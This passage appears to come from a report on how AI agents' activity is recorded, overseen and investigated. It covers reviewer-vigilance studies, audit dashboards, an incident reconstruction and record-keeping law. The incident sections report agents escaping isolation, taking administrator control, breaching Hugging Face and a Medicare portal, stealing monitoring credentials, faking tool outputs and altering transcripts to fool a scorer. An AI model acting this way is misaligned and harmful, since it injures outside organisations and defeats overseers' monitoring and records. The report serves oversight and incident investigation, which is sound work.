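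*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers did better, but people who used AI agents more often did not.

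Seeing the checks fail helped participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task's checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an occasional warning will not keep reviewers careful for long.

A better display may not make people much more accurate at judging an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, shows its users. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve people used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They judged 35 of 48 correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took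 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

One reason may be that the ticks next to the requirements came from the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. In an earlier study by the same team, people who saw the agent's steps as a flowchart recognised only 39% of wrong answers, and several said the process had looked reasonable. With a list of requirements and assumptions they recognised 65%, although the tasks were not evenly matched. For the example agent, a tick should come from an independent source wherever possible. "Customer approved the deletion" should link to the customer's message, and "all tests passed" should list the tests.

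In the largest study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one of the permission requests they saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people may do better on real work, but the decline over a session is consistent with ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission requests.

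The study also suggests how a person and a classifier would work together. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so a system that stopped a command if either objected would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A system that required both to object would have caught only 137. People would probably look harder at a command that arrived with a warning than at one in a long series of routine requests. Still, developers should not let a reviewer dismiss an urgent alert with one click. They could require the reviewer to name the evidence that the action was harmless.

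Reviewers seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though this may be partly because plans more often need changes. The example agent's overseers could approve a plan that lists which files the agent may delete, instead of approving 50 separate commands. They should also change reviewers every hour or two and include planted cases in each shift, so they can see if reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

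Automated reviewers don't tire in this way, and the classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But automated reviewers can lose evidence when they summarise, as the auditing agent that Treutlein and colleagues tested did. An alert should therefore link to the reviewer's note on the run as well as to an overall score.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. There is little evidence on how well people do this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. In interviews for *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers described overseeing agents mostly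 through spot checks and rules of thumb. None of the experiments above tested professional overseers with a dashboard for a deployed agent.

### Two existing dashboards

Existing products that display agents' activity cover only part of this list. SD Audit is a web dashboard that comes with *Springdrift*. GitLab, which makes software for developers, released a beta version of its AI Governance Dashboard in 2026. The table compares what each dashboard displays, according to its maker.

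| Panel | SD Audit | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Daily activity and token use | Agents, sessions and tool calls over 7 or 30 days; the busiest projects |
| Health of the record | None described | A command that checks the setup |
| Version running | None described | The model behind a session |
| Learning signals | Outcomes of the agent's work | None described |
| Memory writes | None described | None described |
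| Internal signals | None described | None described |
| Permissions | Decisions by the safety gates | Whether the agents in use match the approved ones |
| Open alerts | None described | Events that a separate security system can receive |

SD Audit is for reviewing past activity, so it would not help an overseer who has to act within minutes. Its most useful display for oversight is probably the record of safety gates, which check inputs, tool calls and outputs. Over 23 days the gates made 4,835 decisions, and in 37% of them they did not accept the item unchanged. *Springdrift* attributes this rate to active development, during which the thresholds and the models behind the agent were changing. An overseer would need to see the gate's version next to the count to tell whether the agent or the gate had changed. In the log, 77.5% of entries are classed as successes, but a model within the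 system writes those entries, so the figure is not an independent measure of how well the agent did.

GitLab's dashboard is broader, covering its own agents as well as outside ones such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It shows how each total has changed since the previous period, which would reveal that a team started using a new tool last week. For GitLab's own agents, an overseer can open a session to see the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called and the project it changed, and can download a copy that nobody can edit. Sessions from Cursor and Codex arrive every 30 minutes. If the example agent's sessions arrived at that interval, it could complete about 2,100 runs before the overseer saw any of them.

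These displays show who used which agent on what, which companies often can't tell today. But they count activity and don't show the agent's internal state. If Tuesday's update made the example agent delete test files in ten runs, the dashboard would still show one agent, 100,000 sessions and about 5 million tool calls. Ten extra calls would change the last figure by 0.0002%. The dashboard would not show the new weights or the note from the web page, so the customer would probably be the first to notice.

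## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a security incident. Four days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably caused it. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

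On 26 August, OpenAI published its own reconstruction, and so did three outsiders whom it had invited in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Their experience suggests an order of work for investigating any learning agent:

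1. Preserve the state that containment or normal operation would destroy.
2. Establish which versions were running.
3. Build a timeline.
4. Measure how much of the activity the records cover.
5. Test explanations by replay.
6. Trace the cause into training.

Mistakes in early steps carry over into later ones. An investigator who has the wrong version will replay the wrong agent, and one who does not know what the records cover cannot tell whether a missing event never happened or was not recorded.

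### The three alerts

OpenAI had three alerts to work from before it understood what was going on:

| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym were scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
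| 19 July | Unusual calls to identity systems, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the responders identified the right test and behaviour. They had enough information but did not see how serious the behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that an internal team had watched an agent use the message board a month earlier. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

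The response to the second alert closed the route the agents had used to reach the internet, but did not address their tendency to look for one. They reached it by another route within a day of the tests resuming. The delay after the third alert gave the agents time to read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, so an investigator should check that tool's later data against another source.

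Investigators need a timeline of what the overseers knew as well as one of what the agents did. Otherwise, they may recommend more logging when the problem was that nobody acted on the existing logs.

### Preserving the evidence

Containing an agent can destroy evidence about it. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that switching to a new package server on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may survive there, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

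On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also reimaged compromised machines, which means replacing everything on their disks. Responders should copy a disk before reimaging it, because it may hold the only trace of what the agent ran on that machine.

OpenAI copied the message board the same day. The copy contained 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual prefix for messages. Most were fragments of files, and Wijk and colleagues pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. But the agents had gained administrator rights over the new server on 13 July and again on 19 July, so they could have edited the board before anyone copied it. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think a significant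 change is unlikely, though they cannot rule it out. An hourly copy to a tamper-evident log that the agents could not reach would have removed most of this doubt.

The board also shows that an agent's memory may be somewhere its developers never planned. The board carried information from one run to another, as the example agent's notes file does, but a checklist of the agents' official components would have left it out. Investigators should look for any shared server, cache or outside account that one agent could write to and another could read.

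Lawyers may also want the evidence, which is another reason to suspend routine deletion as soon as an incident comes to light. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Establishing the versions

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public. The public version ran with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, but OpenAI had turned these off for the copies in the test. An investigator who knew only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" might wrongly conclude that customers had been using an agent that behaved this way.

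Finding every copy also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family and locked away the family's weights, but it found another checkpoint from that family on 29 July. A version record that lists each checkpoint's parent would probably have shortened the search, because responders could have looked up all the model's descendants at once.

The alert on 19 July involved another internal model. Its agents had found material that earlier agents left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. Anyone who examined only that model's weights and prompt would have missed the earlier agents' contribution.

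### Building a timeline

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. So Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent learned the time $t_1$ at step $k_1$ and $t_2$ at step $k_2$, the estimate for step $k$ is

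$$t = t_1 + \frac{k - k_1}{k_2 - k_1}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Suppose the clock read 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 140. The formula puts step 120 at 14:05. But if step 101 was a program that ran for nine minutes, step 120 happened at about 14:09:30.

To test the method, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test is easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster together. The investigators think some estimates near the beginnings and ends of transcripts may be wrong by hours.

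Errors of a minute or two in the estimated times rarely affect the overall account of an incident, but they can make it unclear which agent learned from which. At least three agents seem to have faked a tool's output shortly before another agent announced a method for doing so. They may have discovered the method independently, or the estimated times may be in the wrong order.

Readers can check the two reconstructions against each other for some events. OpenAI dates the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. Both date an agent's discovery of exposed Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and Wijk and colleagues count two. Agreement between the reconstructions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the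 attack from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

This work is unnecessary if the harness records the time of every step. At eight bytes each, the times for the example agent's 5 million daily decisions would take up 40 MB.

### Measuring coverage

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion steps it already knew about, so activity it did not know about was likely to be missing. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It also tried to trace about 300 messages concerning the attack, succeeded with 25%, and estimated from this that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

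OpenAI then supplied 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's name, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project, but they learned from the new transcripts that it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others. They also learned that agents had altered entries in their transcripts.

For the larger set, they drew another 100 random messages and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found 93. For six more, it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action. (The categories in their table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.)

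How much can 100 messages establish? Finding 93 makes 93% the best estimate of coverage, but a somewhat higher or lower true value could easily have produced the same result. The usual lower limit is the coverage $p$ at which a sample would contain 93 or more traceable messages only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=93}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k} = 0.025$$

This gives a $p$ of about 86%. A matching calculation gives an upper limit of 97%. Here are the ranges for all the samples:

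| What someone searched for | Found | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of an attack message, first set, first search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| Writer of an attack message, first set, second search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Writer of an attack message, first set, larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Action behind a message, larger set | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
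| Agent behind a message, larger set | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of it. Both figures are reasonable, but the sample alone does not rule out slightly lower ones. The board held about 63,000 non-file messages, so the transcripts may be missing the actions behind 1,800 to 8,800 of them.

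The ranges are also valid only if the search makes no mistakes. The first two rows use the same 15 messages and the same transcripts, but the second search found twice as many. A larger sample would not have fixed that.

The investigators could have missed important events despite high coverage. If one message in 1,000 revealed a second target, there would be about 63 such messages, but a sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of including none. The sample also excludes communication that never reached the board, such as the files some agents exchanged through outside services.

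The gaps were not random, either. Some agents' containers, the isolated environments they worked in, were occasionally reset, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent mentioned in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts stopped early, which is one reason the investigators could not establish how agents tried to cheat when they finally submitted their answers. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. A harness should record why each run ended.

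The example agent's developers could do the same with a random sample of the deletions that the file server recorded. If they check 299 and find them all in the agent's log, they can be 95% confident that coverage is above 99%, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%.

### Altered entries and unreliable analysts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, contain tool results that an agent had faked. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were obvious small tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned a different one, and the agent welcomed the success in its reasoning. A better forgery would have been harder to find. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because these entries were already false when they were recorded.

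OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts unless those were in a different log. An investigator should ask which log each finding is based on and compare a sample of entries across the logs.

There was also too much material for people to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million each, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

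These analysts produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

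The answers also depended on how the investigators worded their questions. At least 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and around 50% did under looser ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was shielding other agents, although they noticed no case of it lying.

Investigators with more time could use analysts based on an unrelated model, plant known events in some transcripts to see how many the analysts find, and read a random selection of transcripts themselves, since otherwise they will mostly read passages the analysts flagged as interesting.

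### Limits on scope and access

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, covering 26 June to 13 July. The questions excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose and how well OpenAI responded. The investigators could ask for more data but could not themselves collect it from OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

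OpenAI gave them more than they had originally agreed, including two extra visits and most of the transcripts. But the public still has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the three alerts and what went wrong in training.

### Testing explanations without the model

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to the agents' tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their AI analysts examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Most agents must have had both motives, so the transcripts alone can't establish which one mattered more.

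A rerun could test whether knowing that the scorer never reads transcripts changes an agent's decision to join. The investigators could restore an agent to the point just before it joined, in a simulated copy of Hugging Face, and give it this information in half of the runs. If 90% of agents join without the information and 50% join with it, the investigators would need about 17 runs of each kind, according to the formula used earlier for comparing checkpoints.

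The investigators could not try this, because OpenAI had encrypted the research model's weights and closed them to researchers, including its own. OpenAI had good reason to lock up a model whose copies had just broken into another company, but doing so kept the investigators from examining an important piece of evidence. They could question GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and might have behaved differently from the research model.

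Developers could reduce this conflict by using separate procedures for recomputation and reruns. Recomputing a recorded run needs no tools or network, so the main risk is theft of the weights, and the usual procedure for opening sealed records should be enough. A rerun lets the model act again, so it should wait until the developers have an isolated simulation they trust.

OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments of its own, in which agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they used its production harness and system prompt. This is good evidence that the setup matters, but OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

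Two other possible causes, an unsolved task and a large reasoning allowance, are also hard to separate. The 198 tasks (out of 898) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to use the board, but an agent with an impossible task probably works longer, so the records mix the two effects. Rerunning agents with small and large allowances, on both possible and impossible tasks, would separate them.

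### Tracing the cause into training

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs and found the same habits there. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original got access to it, copied it and received a reward. In one of the runs that produced the research model, out-of-bounds probing of surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

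The model had also been in training while the earlier message board was in use. Any habit it learned from that board would still have been in its weights after OpenAI erased the board, which could explain why agents rebuilt one so soon.

These findings make it likely that training caused the habit, but they do not prove it. The reviewers knew what they were looking for, and a behaviour can become more common during training for several reasons. A stronger test would be to give the same impossible tasks to a series of checkpoints from that run and see whether the habit grew after rewards for similar behaviour. OpenAI could then repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint without those rewards. It would need the training state, the reward records and permission to use the locked weights.

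### The perception record in the Tempe crash

Accident investigators have sometimes been able to read a record of internal state directly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

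The car's radar first detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away (Fortune, 2019). The software classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely.

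Because the investigators had the software's classifications, they could trace the failure to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A record of only steering and braking would have shown that the car failed to stop, but not whether the sensors had missed the pedestrian or the software had misjudged where she was going.

The perception data covered only part of the cause. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

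Uber's engineers had given the software categories such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and the investigators needed only a few seconds of data from one car. The ExploitGym agents' activations have no such labels. The closest equivalent was the agents' written reasoning, in which they were unusually frank about cheating and why they joined the attack. Investigators may not be able to count on such frankness from later models.

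### Late discovery in the Australian Medicare case

None of these steps can begin until someone discovers the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems also failed to detect it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives most of the dates that followed:

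| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it while reviewing older training and test activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency | 89 |
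| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI made the discovery because it was reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would probably have found nothing. On the example agent's schedule, an investigator in mid-August would still have the transcript and checkpoint from June, but would have to recompute the activations.

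OpenAI says it waited another 26 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but Services Australia would want to check this against its own logs. If an agency keeps such logs for 90 days and is notified on day 84, it has six days to save them.

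## What deployed systems record and what the law requires

OpenAI could still investigate the Medicare access two months later because it had kept the transcripts. The laws on such records mostly cover event logs and documents that describe a system. None of the laws discussed here requires developers to routinely keep old checkpoints.

### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices, or systems used for listed purposes, such as filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness. The example agent writes software, which is not a listed purpose. But if its developers also sold it to employers for ranking job applicants, the developers would be the provider and each employer would be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system.

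Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these duties:

| Article | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control | At least six months |
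| 18 | The provider keeps the technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

None of the four applies yet. The start date for systems on the list of uses was 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved it to 2 December 2027. Safety components in products have until 2 August 2028. That regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that delays in technical standards and in setting up national assessment bodies made compliance harder than expected.

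Article 12 gives little detail about what to log. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The developers of the applicant-ranking agent would have to decide which events are relevant. They might log every ranking but leave out the note that changed how the agent ranks.

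Article 12's logging duty arguably extends to identifying the weights and notes in use, because a log that omits them could easily miss a substantial modification. According to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, this is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 with tracking experiments, versioning data and assigning identifiers that let someone reconstruct how a model was made. This seems a sensible way to comply, but the Article mentions none of these methods.

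Even a detailed log of the system may leave out what the people using it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For the applicant-ranking agent, it would help to record whether a recruiter read the applications before accepting the ranking.

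The six-month minimum is also short for an agent with a long memory. Suppose the agent writes a misleading note in January and rejects an applicant because of it in August. If the provider keeps logs only for the minimum period, the log of where the note came from may already be gone. The technical documentation would survive for ten years. It includes the system's version and how that relates to earlier versions, the hardware, and the origin and main characteristics of the training data. An investigator could use it to find out how the agent was supposed to learn, but it doesn't record what the agent did, such as which note it used in August.

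When a provider rents a model, the most important part of the version record belongs to another company. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to ask for a stable identifier for the weights and notice of any change, though the Act doesn't specifically require either.

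### Preserving a system after an incident

Article 73 comes closest to protecting the weights. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

It is unclear how this applies to an agent that changes every night, because a nightly update alters the system without being part of an investigation. A rollback also alters the system, but Article 20 requires providers to correct a non-compliant system immediately. The developers could avoid most of this conflict by saving the weights, notes and harness before the next update or rollback.

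National authorities can demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data when they need them for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The provisions that grant this access do not mention model weights.

The Commission's AI Office has broader powers over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as the example agent's developers did. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to give access to its system and explain it. It can also order the company to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. That probably covers checkpoints, saved notes and any stored activations. But an order can't recover what the company has already deleted, so these powers are most useful when the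 company keeps good records without being ordered to.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Other parts of the Act apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to give developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with those parts, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the models that pose the greatest risks.

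Companies that sign this chapter agree to document each model's architecture, evaluations, safety measures and how it fits into larger systems, and to keep these records for at least ten years after the model's release. After a serious incident, they must report the outputs that led to it and the inputs that produced those outputs, and keep the information they gather for at least five years. They can't write such a report about an agent without a transcript, and for a learning agent they would often also need the notes it had loaded. The Code doesn't list agent memory among the records to keep.

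The Code mainly treats weights as something to protect from theft. A company has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights. The security measures also include a register of every device and location that holds a copy. The register would help an investigator find a surviving checkpoint, but it doesn't stop the company from deleting one.

Companies generally have to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a change undermines a report's conclusions. The example agent would go through about 180 versions in that time, so its developers would need their own rule for deciding which updates were important enough to report early.

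### Planned changes in Europe and in medical software

High-risk systems normally need a new assessment after a substantial modification. Requiring one after every nightly update would rule out most learning agents, so Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider decided on it in advance and described it and its effect on performance in the documentation for the first assessment.

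The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical software. Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued guidance on using them for software that contains AI. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
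3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the guidance, if a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

The example agent's developers could borrow this approach even though the FDA has no authority over them. Their plan might allow a nightly update to the weights if the new version makes fewer than eight unapproved deletions in 280 test tasks, the alert threshold suggested for the dashboard. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and "learn whatever users reward" is too open-ended to qualify. The notes are a bigger obstacle because the agent edits them 10,000 times a day, too often to test each edit formally. A workable plan would probably limit what a note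 can affect, for example by stopping any note from granting permission to delete files.

Both schemes rely on a description written before the agent starts learning. The evidence that an update stayed within the plan consists of test results and documents, so an overseer who suspects the tests missed something would still want the checkpoint.

### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers cars that can stay in their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. Each car needs a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs events such as the driving system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre, detecting a collision or failing severely. Each entry includes the date, the time and a number identifying the software version.

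That number makes this rule more precise than Article 12, because an investigator can match each event to a version without relying on the manufacturer's release dates. The rule would work for a learning agent only if the number changed with every weight update.

The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which is meant to cover about six months of driving. The example agent makes 5 million decisions a day, so 2,500 entries would cover only 43 seconds of its decisions. So few entries are enough for the regulation because its main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. In the Tempe crash, a recorder like this could have shown that the system was driving, but not that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

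### Incident reports under US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require independent audits, although an early version of the bill would have.

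Under the law, an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. To recognise this, the developer would need transcripts, the monitors' results, and a record of what the model had been told about the test. Tampering with weights or stealing them also counts if it causes death or injury. To establish that, the developer would need access logs and hashes of the original weights. But the law doesn't require developers to keep any of these. A company that records little will discover fewer incidents, and the time allowed for reporting starts only when it discovers one.

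The definition is also narrow. The Medicare access probably would not have qualified because nobody was injured, so OpenAI's 26-day delay would not have breached the 15-day deadline.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, both while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. The earlier wording would have been more useful to investigators, although outsiders would also need the tested weights to repeat a test.

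### What model providers keep

Most companies that deploy agents rent the model, so what they can investigate depends on the provider's terms. OpenAI's documentation in 2025 gave 30 days as the usual limit for keeping text that customers' software sent to its models through its API. Anthropic promised to delete most such text within 30 days. Both made exceptions for suspected misuse and legal duties. An employer therefore needs its own log, because the provider would usually delete its copy about five months before the AI Act's six-month minimum ends.

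Customers with zero-retention terms depend on their own logs even more, because the provider has the weights but no text to replay.

Customers can record prompts, answers and tool calls as these pass through their own software, but they often can't record the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI's API returns a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted copy that the customer can store and send back but not read. Memory can be just as hard to record when it is part of the provider's product. Commercial products may have memory settings, but *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* notes that these products often don't let users see all of the underlying system or control it completely.

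Only some model names refer to fixed weights. OpenAI has offered dated names for fixed versions and undated names that it can redirect to newer ones. Anthropic has promised in its documentation that models with the same date in their names are identical on every platform and don't change.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in its serving software had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers meant for longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers who recorded only the model name would have had no record of the change. Anthropic also said that its privacy controls had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

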